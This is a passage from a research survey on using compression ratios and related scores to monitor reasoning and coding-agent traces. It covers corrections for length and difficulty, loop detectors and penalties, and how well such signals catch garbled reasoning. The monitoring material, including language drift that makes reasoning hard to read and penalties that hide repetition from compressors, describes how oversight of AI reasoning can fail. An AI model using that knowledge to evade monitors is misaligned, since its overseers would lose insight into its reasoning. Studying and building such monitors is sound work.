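The largest attempt to control for task difficulty used CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of 413,278 coding-agent traces covering more than 51,000 tasks. Many tasks had both passing and failing runs. The analysis paired a passing run with a failing run on the same task and checked how often a given behaviour identified the failing run. Chance would give 50%, and a signal had to exceed 55% to count as real.

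The total number of shell commands barely predicted failure when runs on the same task were compared. In one part of the collection, with 77,169 traces, the failing run had more commands than the passing run in 70% of pairs drawn from different tasks, but in only 53% of pairs from the same task. Making four or more shell calls in a row also predicted failure overall, but reached only 53.5% on the same task. Some sensible-sounding habits, such as running a test between consecutive edits, were slightly more common in the failing run.

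Repeated commands still predicted failure after correction. When only one run in a pair had issued exactly the same shell command twice in its first 30%, that run was the failing one in 59.6% of 6,510 pairs. Editing three or more files early was a stronger predictor, at 63.7%. The results depended heavily on sample size. In an earlier pass over 2,000 traces, repeated commands scored 52.3% and would have been discarded, while a long opening stretch of thought scored 59.5%. On the full 77,169 traces, the long opening thought fell to 51.0%.

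The result for repeated commands is encouraging for compression, since compressors detect exact repeats, but the analysis only counted commands and did not compress anything. The 59.6% figure also overstates the effect because it leaves out ties, the pairs in which both runs or neither repeated a command. The data contain at least 12,286 pairs, the number usable for another behaviour, so counting each tie as half would lower the figure to 55% at most.

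Run length may also be affecting the results. The analysis explains the odd result for testing between edits by noting that failing runs go on longer without making progress, which gives them more opportunities to show any pattern. The same could apply to repeated commands, because the first 30% of a long run is longer than the first 30% of a short one.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Continue or Restart?* by cutting every run at the same number of tokens. They analysed 147,002 traces from four combinations of model and scaffold, and tried to predict outcomes from counts of behaviour, including repeated shell commands. After 20,000 tokens, the counts could not separate passing from failing runs on the same task (AUROC around 0.50). A small language model trained to read the traces did no better. These results make it doubtful that early repetition helps much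 in predicting a run's outcome once task and length are fixed. They don't directly contradict the CoderForge result, though, because the agents were different and repeated commands were one count among many.

### Length can affect accuracy too

Length is more than a nuisance to remove, because writing more can itself help a model reach the right answer. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave models the same maths questions under 31 different prompts. Some limited the number of words or steps. Others asked for bullet points, bad grammar, no spaces, or reasoning in Chinese. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on one set of 500 questions:

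| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 10 | 42% |
| Use only bullet points | 185 | 75% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Use only numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| Respond in Chinese | 326 | 75% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

Most of the 31 prompts fell close to a single curve of accuracy against length, whatever style they specified. Lee and colleagues propose that each question has a "token complexity", the minimum number of tokens a given model needs to answer it. Their rule, which predicted a correct answer whenever the response exceeded this minimum, was right about 90% to 97% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because they fitted each question's minimum to the same 31 answers they used to test the rule.

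Results followed the curve less closely for weaker models on harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70% with 194 tokens of bullet points but only 63% with 304 tokens of numbers and equations, so style did matter there. The tests also covered only mathematics, and only models from 2024.

These styles produce very different text, which is a problem for a compression score. Ungrammatical notes and full sentences probably have different compression ratios, but GPT-4o's accuracy was 79% with one and 81% with the other, so a score that separated them would be detecting the prompt.

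Longer reasoning is also not always more accurate, so anyone correcting for length has to estimate how length relates to accuracy for the model and tasks in question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared several answers to the same question from reasoning models and found that the shorter ones were generally more accurate, especially on harder maths. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) scaled the lengths within each problem and found that accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell.

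### Fixed-size windows

The weakest correction is to compress the same number of bytes from every trace. This needs no statistics, and it removes the advantage that long traces get because compressors do poorly on the first bytes they read.

The choice of which bytes to compress still matters. Using only the opening misses any repetition that develops later, a drawback that *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* notes for truncation generally. It also excludes runs that end before the window is full. Sliding the window along the trace and keeping the lowest ratio can catch later repetition, but it makes the result depend on trace length again. Suppose 1 ordinary window in 100 falls below the threshold by chance. If the windows are independent, a trace with 5 windows has a 5% chance of a false flag, and a trace with 50 has a 39% chance. The threshold for the lowest ratio therefore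 has to depend on the number of windows.

Using windows of equal length doesn't correct for difficulty or style. *AlphaZip* (2024) ran gzip on the first 10,000 characters of eight works by each of four writers. The average compression ratio ranged from 0.44 for W.B. Yeats to 0.48 for Winston Churchill. Length doesn't explain these differences. A hard task can change an agent's vocabulary in every window, just as an author's habits do.

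### Length matching

Length matching keeps whole traces but compares each failed run only with successful runs of about the same length, say within 10%. If the failed runs still have lower compression ratios, total length can't explain the difference.

Matching drops the runs that have no match, and these may be the most interesting ones. In the study by Majgaonkar and colleagues, the agent Prometheus's longest successful run on SWE-bench Lite, the smaller benchmark, was 192 steps, while its longest failed run was 691. Matching would discard nearly every failure longer than 192 steps, and those runs are likely to contain the worst loops.

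Matching traces by length also doesn't correct for difficulty. A successful 50,000-token trace may come from an unusually thorough run on an easy task, while a failed trace of the same length may come from a typical run on a hard one. The two may contain quite different amounts of code, test output and backtracking.

### Regression on log length

Regression keeps all the runs. It estimates the ratio to expect at each length and scores a trace by how far it departs from that:

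> expected ratio = a − b · log₁₀(length in bytes)
>
> adjusted score = actual ratio − expected ratio

Suppose normal traces give a = 0.70 and b = 0.08. The expected ratio is then 0.46 at 1,000 bytes, 0.38 at 10,000 and 0.30 at 100,000. A ratio of 0.30 is therefore normal for a trace of 100,000 bytes but 0.08 below the expected ratio for one of 10,000. With the logarithm, each tenfold increase in length lowers the expected ratio by the same amount, which fits the steep early fall better than a straight line in bytes would. For zlib, the line should flatten at longer lengths because of its limited window.

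The adjusted score depends on which traces are used to fit the line. A loop lowers the ratio and also lengthens the trace, so length is partly a symptom of the problem. If the fit includes many looping traces, the line drops at longer lengths and those traces begin to look normal. Fitting the line to runs that people have checked avoids this, although long, healthy runs may be scarce. Deliberate padding can also distort the adjusted score, since it changes both the length and the ratio.

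Difficulty can go into the regression as another variable, but it is hard to measure. The size of the required fix doesn't indicate difficulty reliably. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that needed at most ten changes in a single file and that human annotators had rated easy, yet none of the 19 agents solved them. For reasoning problems, Kaiser and colleagues measure workload from the structure of the problem, such as the number of steps in a model solution. Where no such information exists, they use the length of the correct answer from the most efficient model that solved the problem. They designed this measure to compare verbosity, but it could also serve as a control here.

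An agent's pass rate on other attempts at the same task is a more direct measure of difficulty. The pass rate has to come from the same agent, because tasks that are hard for one agent aren't always as hard for another. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude and Codex agents both attempted 15 tasks, and their pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.75. On six of the tasks, one agent passed some attempts and failed others, while the other agent either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A pass rate from three or four attempts is very noisy, so regressing on it will remove only part of the effect of difficulty.

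### Comparison within the same task, model and scaffold

The strongest correction is to compare only runs in which the same model, in the same scaffold, attempted the same task. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs for a task with two successes and three failures. The detector gets one point for each pair in which it scores the failed run as worse, and half a point for a tie. Dividing the total points across all tasks by the total number of pairs gives a within-task AUROC. In the invented example, this would be 0.5 if the flag detected only difficulty.

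Holding the task fixed is not enough. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, their result about length reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. But each agent had attempted each task only once, so every comparison was between different agents, and better agents may do more checking. The reversal shows that the original result was unreliable, but not that an agent improves its chances by taking more steps.

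The model and the scaffold also both need to be held constant. Majgaonkar and colleagues ran a different model in each scaffold on each benchmark, so we can't tell whether the model or the scaffold caused SWE-agent's runs to have two to three times as many steps as those of OpenHands. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) raises this objection to earlier studies of agent traces.

Within-task comparison needs tasks with both passing and failing runs, and these are fairly rare. In the largest part of the data used by Srinivasan and colleagues, 67,074 runs covered only 6,306 tasks, and runs of the same task mostly ended the same way. Their outcomes had a correlation of 0.80, so by the standard formula those runs estimate the overall pass rate about as precisely as 7,700 independent runs would. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, as Srinivasan and colleagues do for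 their within-task results. In the CoderForge data, about a third of the tasks in the 77,169-trace part had both a pass and a fail. Results from these borderline tasks may not carry over to tasks that an agent always solves or never solves.

Two attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length, so comparing scores within a task does not correct for length. Adjusting the scores for length before comparing them corrects this. Chance differences remain, such as one run happening to open a very large file.

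Within-task comparison is mainly useful for testing a score on past runs. An agent working on a new task usually has no earlier attempts to compare against, so a live flag has to use windows or regression instead.

### Verbosity, code, language and templates

Some models write more than others to do the same work. In *Compress-Distill*, gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen model had similar accuracy, but on the easy arithmetic gpt-oss-120b used 716 characters on average and Qwen used 1,750. Kaiser and colleagues found that tokens per unit of work varied ninefold across models on one benchmark. Among the 12 models whose reasoning they could see, the average zlib ratio ranged from 0.052 to 0.255. A threshold that suits one of these models would flag either nearly all of another model's traces or none of them.

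A separate baseline for each model is the obvious way to correct for writing style, but a model that loops constantly will look normal against its own average. The most compressible text came from a small 1.5-billion-parameter model and appeared to be real repetition, which this correction could hide. The unadjusted ratio is therefore worth reporting alongside the adjusted one.

Code and tables repeat keywords, indentation and column marks, so they usually compress better than prose. An agent that pastes in a long function or puts its results in a table may get a low compression ratio without repeating any of its reasoning. Scoring prose, code and tables separately prevents this. Code can also be cleaned before it is scored. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) removes comments and embedded data, and replaces text strings and numbers with generic tokens, before measuring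 the entropy of agents' programs.

Language affects the compression ratio through both grammar and character encoding. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so the same argument has a different size and byte pattern in each language. Traces in different languages need separate baselines, and a trace that switches language needs to be split where the switch occurs.

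Shuffling is another way to correct for language and vocabulary. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) compares the entropy per word of English, Finnish and Chinese texts with that of randomised versions. The same can be done with a trace by shuffling its words, compressing both versions and taking the difference between the compression ratios. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary but breaks up repeated phrases, so the difference mostly reflects word order. A looping trace should compress much better than its shuffled copy, but so will a trace full of standard headings. Shuffling also doesn't correct for difficulty.

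Those headings often come from the scaffold. Of the two scaffolds that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared most closely, SWE-agent has 350 characters of instructions and OpenHands has 5,602, which prescribe an eight-phase workflow. If an agent writes out the name of each phase as it goes, its ratio falls because it is following instructions. Deleting fixed strings before compression removes this repeated wording.

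A scaffold changes what the agent does, so deleting its strings from the trace can't remove its influence. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) took away four models' specialised tools and left them only a command line. All four then re-edited files less often, but the median size of a run's largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54 for one model and fell from 26 to 13 for another. Subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold would be wrong for at least one of those models, so each pairing of model and scaffold needs its own baseline.

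## Catching loops and garbled text

A reasoning model that gets stuck can write the same sentence hundreds of times. This usually lowers the compression ratio far more than length, difficulty or writing style does, so exact loops are the easiest fault for a compressor to find. Loops that restate an idea in new words are harder to detect. Garbled text is harder still, because normal technical writing can have an equally high ratio.

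### How a model gets stuck

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* counts a response as looping if any 30-token string occurs in it at least 20 times. The researchers tested open-weight reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths contest, at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token; at zero, the model always picks the most probable one. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures, and larger models in the same family looped less. At temperature zero, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose traces it was trained on, looped in 4%.

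The gap between student and teacher suggests that the student learned imperfectly. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. A student that can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones will spread the 70% over all five, giving each 14%, so restating the fact becomes the most probable choice. At temperature zero the student restates it, returns to the same point and restates it again. The researchers trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions. The models got stuck this way and solved 5.5% of the puzzles, while guessing would have solved 20%. With shorter paths the correct step was easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared.

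Harder problems also produce more loops in real models. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of those to the easiest. Even a flag that catches only real loops will therefore be raised more often on harder problems.

A loop tends to reinforce itself because the model assigns the repeated text a higher probability with each pass. In the puzzle, including just one loop in every thousand training examples pushed the probability of another repeat towards 1. *Circular Reasoning* similarly found that entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, fell towards zero as a loop began. Loops are the best case for compression, since each further pass adds almost nothing to the compressed size.

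Raising the temperature breaks most loops but doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. On a version of the puzzle that allowed some exploration, the trained model took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, whereas a perfect learner would have taken 25. More than half the steps in a trace can be wasted even when the model doesn't get stuck in a tight loop.

### Loops of sentences and loops of digits

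*Circular Reasoning* reports no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the result above. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long division, square roots, logic puzzles and paradoxes. It separates "statement loops", which repeat sentences or reasoning, from "numerical loops", which repeat digits. These are its rates for two model families:

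| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Statement loops become rarer with model size in both families, but numerical loops do not, and in Qwen3 they become more common, so the total barely changes. The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, at least for these models.

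Decoding settings matter at least as much as model size. *Circular Reasoning* found loops in about 7% of the distilled 32B model's answers to the 2025 AIME, far below the 37% that *Wait, Wait, Wait* found at temperature zero. The papers also define loops differently, so a loop rate is hard to interpret without both the settings and the definition.

Numerical loops are also more likely to be false alarms. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the block 142857 forever, so a model that correctly writes out 500 digits will repeat that block 83 times. Both a compressor and the 30-token rule would flag this answer.

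### Stopping a loop with a compressor

Guardian, a method from Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lil*, uses compression to decide when a model should stop writing. They designed it for sparse attention, a way of speeding up a model by letting each new token draw on only a few of the earlier ones. The model then loses track of what it has written and writes it again. In their tests, sparse attention made outputs up to 90% longer. Guardian works as follows:

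1. Compress the prompt with LZ77, the string-matching method inside gzip, and record the size in bytes.
2. Let the model write 250 tokens.
3. Compress the prompt and everything written so far, and compare the result with the last recorded size.
4. If the size has grown by less than 20 bytes, stop the model. Otherwise, record the new size and return to step 2.

At roughly four bytes per token, 250 tokens are about 1,000 bytes, so the rule stops a model when the ratio for its latest text falls below about 0.02. Early in a run, the compressed size grew by more than one byte per token, or over 250 bytes between checks. After a run had stalled, it grew by less than 0.02 bytes per token, or under 5 bytes between checks. These rates are so far apart that the exact threshold hardly matters. The check is also fast, since compressing 128,000 tokens takes about 34 milliseconds, roughly the time the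 model needs to write one token.

Guardian cut token use by up to 90% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The tests used three fairly small models and 200 problems from each of three maths collections. Most of the saving came from runs that were heading for a wrong answer, and stopping those early does not lower accuracy. In a few settings accuracy rose, because without Guardian the model had found the answer, kept rechecking it and then lost it.

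The 90% figure depends on sparse attention, which causes much of the repetition. With ordinary full attention, Guardian saved between 0% and 18% of tokens, and accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.5 points. Hu and colleagues measured only tokens and accuracy, not the share of loops that the rule caught.

### Preventing loops in training and generation

A compressor can also discourage loops during training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that splits each training response into chunks and compresses each one with zlib, using the text just before the chunk as context. If any chunk shrinks to less than 5% of its original size, the response earns no reward, even if its final answer is correct.

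The 0.05 threshold shouldn't be applied to ordinary text, because the check compresses the tokens' numerical IDs, not their letters. Its window is also only 1,024 bytes. If each ID takes four bytes, the window holds 256 tokens, and the check would miss a loop whose repeated passage is longer than that.

The Lempel-Ziv penalty, from Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, acts earlier still, while the model is choosing its next token. For every candidate token, it calculates how many extra bits an LZ77-style compressor would need if that token came next, and adjusts the model's raw score for it:

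> adjusted score = raw score + 0.15 × extra bits

The compressor looks for matches to the latest 32 tokens in the 512 tokens before them. There are three cases:

- A token that does not occur in the window costs the logarithm (base 2) of the vocabulary size, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000.
- A token that last occurred δ tokens ago, but doesn't continue a repeated string, costs log₂ δ bits. At a distance of 64 tokens that is 6 bits.
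- A token that continues a repeated string costs between −1 and 0 bits, because the compressor only has to lengthen a copy it is already making. The cost approaches −1 as the repeated string gets longer.

The largest possible gap is about 18 bits, which changes the scores by 2.7. Because the model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential, this makes a token that continues a long repeat about 15 times less likely relative to one that is new to the window. This adjustment is limited, so it probably works by steering the model away before the repeat becomes highly probable, and it might not free a model that is already deep in a loop.

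Ginart and colleagues tested the penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, using AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. It cut degenerate repetition to almost zero, even at temperature zero, without reducing accuracy. Two standard penalties did worse. The repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token already used, still left repetition in up to about 4% of responses. The frequency penalty lowers a token's score each time that token appears. In long traces, this suppressed words the model needed, and the model repeated one token until that token's penalty grew too large, then moved on to another.

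The penalty's strength must be tuned carefully, because 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong. The penalty can also interfere with legitimate repetition, such as when a user asks for the letter "a" 100 times.

Both methods complicate later monitoring because they discourage the exact repetition that a compressor detects. A model that avoids repeating its words may still be stuck on the same idea. Ginart and colleagues counted repetition with an exact-match search and a language-model judge, so their near-zero rate doesn't rule this out. Anyone who monitors a model's compression ratio should find out whether its training or decoding penalises repeated text.

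### Repeating an idea in new words

*Wait, Wait, Wait* describes a trace that contains both kinds of loop, one after the other. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair the letters A to L into six alphabetically sorted words and find the probability that the last word contained G. It began sensibly, then kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and later started repeating one sentence without end. In another trace, on a divisibility problem, the model repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. A compressor would easily catch the repeated sentence. How well it caught the other loops would depend on how much wording the repeated attempts shared.

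*Circular Reasoning* finds that models regularly repeat ideas before they repeat words. The researchers sorted sentences into 200 groups according to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Before the model began repeating text exactly, it was already cycling through the same few groups, although the sentences were different. It also used words such as "But" and "Wait" unusually often at this stage.

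They used this to build an early warning for statement loops. A simple classifier reads the activations for each sentence and gives a score x that is higher when the model seems to be looping. The method then keeps a running total:

> new total = max(0, old total + x − r)

Here r is the average score of normal traces. A single high score soon fades from the total, but several close together add up. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, this method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, with an average lead of 37 to 51 sentences, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces.

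That false-alarm rate is too high for stopping runs automatically. On the distilled 7B model, the method caught 74% of loops, with a false-alarm rate of 24%. If 50 runs in 1,000 were going to loop, it would catch 37 of them and raise 228 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be right. The method also needs the model's internal activations, which users of a commercial model can't normally see.

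A text compressor gives no comparable warning when the wording keeps changing. Code length under a language model might fall during this early stage, but this would need testing on traces in which people have marked the loops of repeated ideas. Measuring similarity in meaning is more direct. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures "semantic redundancy", the repetition of similar steps that add nothing new, separately from length.

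### When a compressor beats counting

The 30-token rule is an example of n-gram counting, where an n-gram is a string of n consecutive tokens. N-gram counting detects a sentence that repeats hundreds of times as well as a compressor does, and it also shows exactly which text repeated. Because it has no window, it can find repeats that are too far apart for zlib to detect.

A compressor improves most on the n-gram rule when a loop changes slightly on each pass. Suppose a model keeps writing "Try 41, which fails the second condition, so move on", with 42, 43 and so on in place of 41. Every string of 30 tokens contains a changing number, so none repeats and the n-gram rule misses the loop. zlib copies everything except the digits, so the ratio drops sharply. But the ratio would be just as low if the model were correctly working through a list of cases.

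A compressor also gives a graded score, while a rule that requires 20 repeats misses a long passage that occurs ten times. Lowering the number of repeats would fix that, but could also flag stock phrases and standard headings. The *ZAYA1-8B* report argues for LZ77 on the grounds that the language or subject of the text can bias simple counts. That argument is reasonable, but it is not a test. Ginart and colleagues' comparison comes closer, showing that matching strings works better than penalising single tokens, but it doesn't compare a compressor with counts of longer strings.

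Another simple check is whether the model ran out of tokens. *SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,298 coding responses that had hit a 16,384-token limit, from models including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The 30-token rule marked 86.4% of them as loops, and a manual check found weaker loops among the rest. Flagging every response that hit the limit would therefore have been correct at least 86% of the time. A compressor has to improve on that or detect the loop early enough to save tokens.

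*LoopGuard* (2026) combines several of these signals. It counts a run as a loop only if the text has few distinct words for its length, has a low compression ratio and runs close to the 2,500-token limit. The length condition avoids flagging short, repetitive tables or lists, but it also prevents the rule from flagging a loop until the run is nearly over. Agents can also get stuck repeating actions. *DeLoop* (2026) reports loop rates of 34% to 64% for one Gemini model, but judging those runs requires looking at the actions.

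### Garbled text

Reasoning text can also become hard for people to read. When METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5, it found lines of reasoning such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trace this kind of language to training that rewards only correct final answers. Such training doesn't directly reward or penalise the reasoning text, so the text can drift from ordinary language as long as the answers stay right. Training a model to imitate example traces, by contrast, does penalise departures from them. Separate training runs from the same starting model and data also produced different language habits, so a baseline for one trained version may not suit another.

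They define drift as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, in effect the number of extra bits needed to encode human reasoning and answers with the model's probabilities instead of the true human ones. They prove that imitation puts an upper limit on drift, while reward-only training does not. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that training at the frontier can't make reasoning easier to monitor without reducing performance.

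The second proof doesn't show that the text has to become unreadable. Its divergence measure covers answers as well as reasoning, and a model that earns the maximum reward puts all its probability on one answer. Humans sometimes give other answers, so the divergence is infinite even if the model reasons in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone, but they argue that if familiar reasoning leads to the correct answer on a problem people usually get wrong, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. That may be so, but a reader could still find every sentence clear.

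Researchers have mostly measured unreadable reasoning without compressors. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *CLORE*, treat repetitive and illegible passages as separate faults and use a language model to find and delete both. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility* gives part of a trace to a weaker model and checks whether that model can continue from there. Neither paper tests whether a high compression ratio identifies garbled passages.

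A high compression ratio would probably be a poor way to detect garbled text. Random lower-case letters and spaces use 27 symbols, which need about 4.75 bits each, so text stored at eight bits per character would compress to a ratio of about 0.59. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports average gzip ratios of 0.54 for human prose and 0.59 for machine-written prose, so random letters could have the same ratio as normal machine writing. Longer samples would separate them better, since the ratio for ordinary prose falls with length while the ratio for random letters stays near 0.59. But garbled reasoning consists mostly of real words, which compress better than random letters, and it may repeat them, as in o3's "disclaim disclaim".

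Useful text can have an even higher ratio. A security key or an encoded image written in base64, a standard 64-character alphabet, needs six bits per character and so has a ratio of about 0.75. Dense formulas and abbreviations can also score high because they leave out the predictable words of normal prose. Sullivan and Koller quote "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", written in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, which means that only owners can merge. A programmer could probably work it out, but you couldn't tell from its ratio whether it made sense. Drift can also leave the ratio unchanged, as in another of their examples, where a small model used ordinary words throughout but confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

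The ZAYA1-8B paper notes that a compressor could in principle filter out text with very low or very high compression ratios, but the automatic check it describes filters only for very low ones. To catch gibberish, the developers track the share of tokens with IDs in the top 10% of the tokenizer's range, where they expect unusual tokens to be. This share often rose before other signs of trouble appeared in training. But it could also rise when a model switches language or uses specialised symbols, so it has some of the same weaknesses as a high compression ratio.

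The weaker-model test checks more directly whether the text carries usable information. If a weaker model does better on a problem when it continues from a strange-looking passage than when it starts from scratch, the passage is probably dense rather than meaningless. Failure is less informative, because the weaker model may not know the notation. An untested alternative that needs less compute is to shuffle the words and compare the code length under a language model before and after. Shuffling should make dense but orderly notation much harder to predict, and have less effect on a string of unrelated words.

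## Judging the quality of reasoning on a single problem

Most bad reasoning doesn't loop or turn into gibberish. A model can misread a question or drop a minus sign and still write varied, fluent prose that compresses like any other prose. A compression ratio should therefore be a poor guide to whether the reasoning on a given problem is sound, and the evidence so far supports this. Scores based on a language model's probabilities are a better guide, but they mostly measure how certain the model is, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

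### Compression and accuracy across 12 models

In the most direct test, Kaiser and colleagues used zlib to compress 142,800 traces from 12 models solving CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people, gives 20 to 250 statements that change the clothes, location or habits of whoever fits a description, and asks for one fact about one person at the end.

The researchers cap each trace's ratio at 1, which matters only for very short traces that zlib makes larger. To summarise a model, they use a weighted average called q_trace:

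> q_trace = sum of (tokens × compression ratio) over all traces ÷ total tokens in all traces

A 10,000-token trace therefore counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token one in the average. Across the models, this average ranged from 0.052, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, to 0.255, for GLM-4.5-Air.

The paper's tables also give each model's accuracy. The paper does not report the rank correlation between q_trace and accuracy, but it works out to about 0.36 from those tables. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. With only 12 models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

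Even the 0.36 correlation depends on two models, the 1.5B model and its 7B counterpart, which have the lowest q_trace and solved only 19% and 26% of the puzzles. The correlation among the other ten is close to zero. For example, Phi-4-mini-reasoning had a higher q_trace than Phi-4-reasoning (0.231 versus 0.144) but solved fewer puzzles (26% versus 51%).

Comparing models also doesn't answer the question that matters for monitoring, which is whether, across one model's attempts at the same problem, the more compressible traces are more likely to be wrong. Kaiser and colleagues compare right and wrong answers by length, but not by compression. Among runs that finished, wrong answers took 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones, averaged across 25 models. That extra length alone would probably give the wrong answers a lower compression ratio, even if their reasoning was no more repetitive.

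The paper doesn't oversell the measure. It treats compression as an optional extra and warns that it "does not certify semantic correctness".

### Two averages for the same model

The 1.5B model has a q_trace of 0.052, but the average of its ratios, which weights every trace equally, is 0.175. So its longest traces must be far more repetitive than its typical ones.

An invented example gives similar numbers. Suppose a model writes six traces of 4,000 tokens that compress to a ratio of 0.28, and four traces of 30,000 tokens that get stuck and compress to 0.01. The plain average of the ten ratios is 0.172, but the four long traces contain 83% of the tokens, so q_trace is only 0.055.

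For 10 of the 12 models, the two averages differ by at most 0.035, and some of that difference arises because longer text tends to compress better. The gap is 0.123 for the 1.5B model and 0.091 for the 7B model. A large gap is itself a useful warning, because it suggests the model usually writes normally but occasionally loops at great length.

The choice of average also changes which model looks worst. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has the lowest plain average, at 0.157, although it solved 46% of the puzzles. The correlation with accuracy also drops, from 0.36 to about 0.23, when the plain average is used. Anyone setting a threshold for single traces should look at the full distribution of ratios, since neither average would show that a model produces two very different kinds of trace.

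### A separate threshold for each model

A model that writes compressible traces on one benchmark may not do so on another. Kaiser and colleagues ranked ten of the models by q_trace on three more benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from CogniLoad. They did the same for token efficiency, the number of correct answers per thousand tokens.

| Benchmark | Type of problem | Rank correlation with CogniLoad, q_trace | Rank correlation with CogniLoad, token efficiency |
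|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | −0.152 | 0.806 |
| ProofWriter | Logical proofs | 0.200 | 0.685 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | 0.321 | 0.358 |

The q_trace rankings barely transfer, while the efficiency rankings transfer well to two of the three benchmarks. One likely reason is that the CogniLoad puzzles are repetitive and models quote them. In CogniLoad runs that hit the token limit, an average of 78% of the text near the end overlapped with the prompt, compared with 18% on GSM8K. A model that quotes the rules before applying them will look redundant on CogniLoad and much less so on a two-sentence arithmetic problem.

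Recent frontier models differ from one another too. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest and least compressible traces of four frontier models, while its accuracy was the best on two of three benchmarks and one point behind the best on the third. It is tempting to conclude that dense reasoning is good reasoning. But four models are too few to show that, and short traces have higher ratios anyway. GLM-Z1-32B had the second-highest q_trace on CogniLoad and solved just under half the puzzles. (Whether terse reasoning is easy to monitor is a separate matter.)

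A threshold therefore has to be set for each model and, because transfer between benchmarks is weak, for each type of task.

### Most steps in a good trace are predictable

A score for the whole trace can't show which parts are redundant. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, score each step with "step entropy". They split the reasoning at blank lines and record how uncertain the model was before it chose each token:

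> step entropy = average, over the tokens in the step, of Σ p(w) · log₂(1/p(w))

The sum runs over every token w the model could have written next. Entropy is the expected number of bits needed for the next token before the model chooses it, whereas code length counts the bits for the token it actually wrote. *InfoDensity* (2026) uses the same average and also considers how far the uncertainty falls from one step to the next.

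Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think that low-entropy steps are dispensable. They prove that the information a step gives about the answer, beyond what all the other steps give, can't exceed the step's total entropy. If the earlier steps already make a step nearly certain, reading it adds little. But the proof applies to total entropy, while the formula above divides by length so that long steps don't score high just for being long. A long step with low average entropy could therefore still carry a fair amount of information. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a high-entropy step may be useless.

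To test the idea, they let a model write its full reasoning, replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy with a skip marker, and asked the model to give only its final answer from what was left. Here are the results on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and on the harder AIME from 2024:

| Model | Problems | Tokens removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
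| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | MATH-500 | 30% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | AIME 2024 | 36% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | MATH-500 | 31% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | AIME 2024 | 44% | 65.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 27% | 91.4% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 45% | 79.3% | 81.5% |

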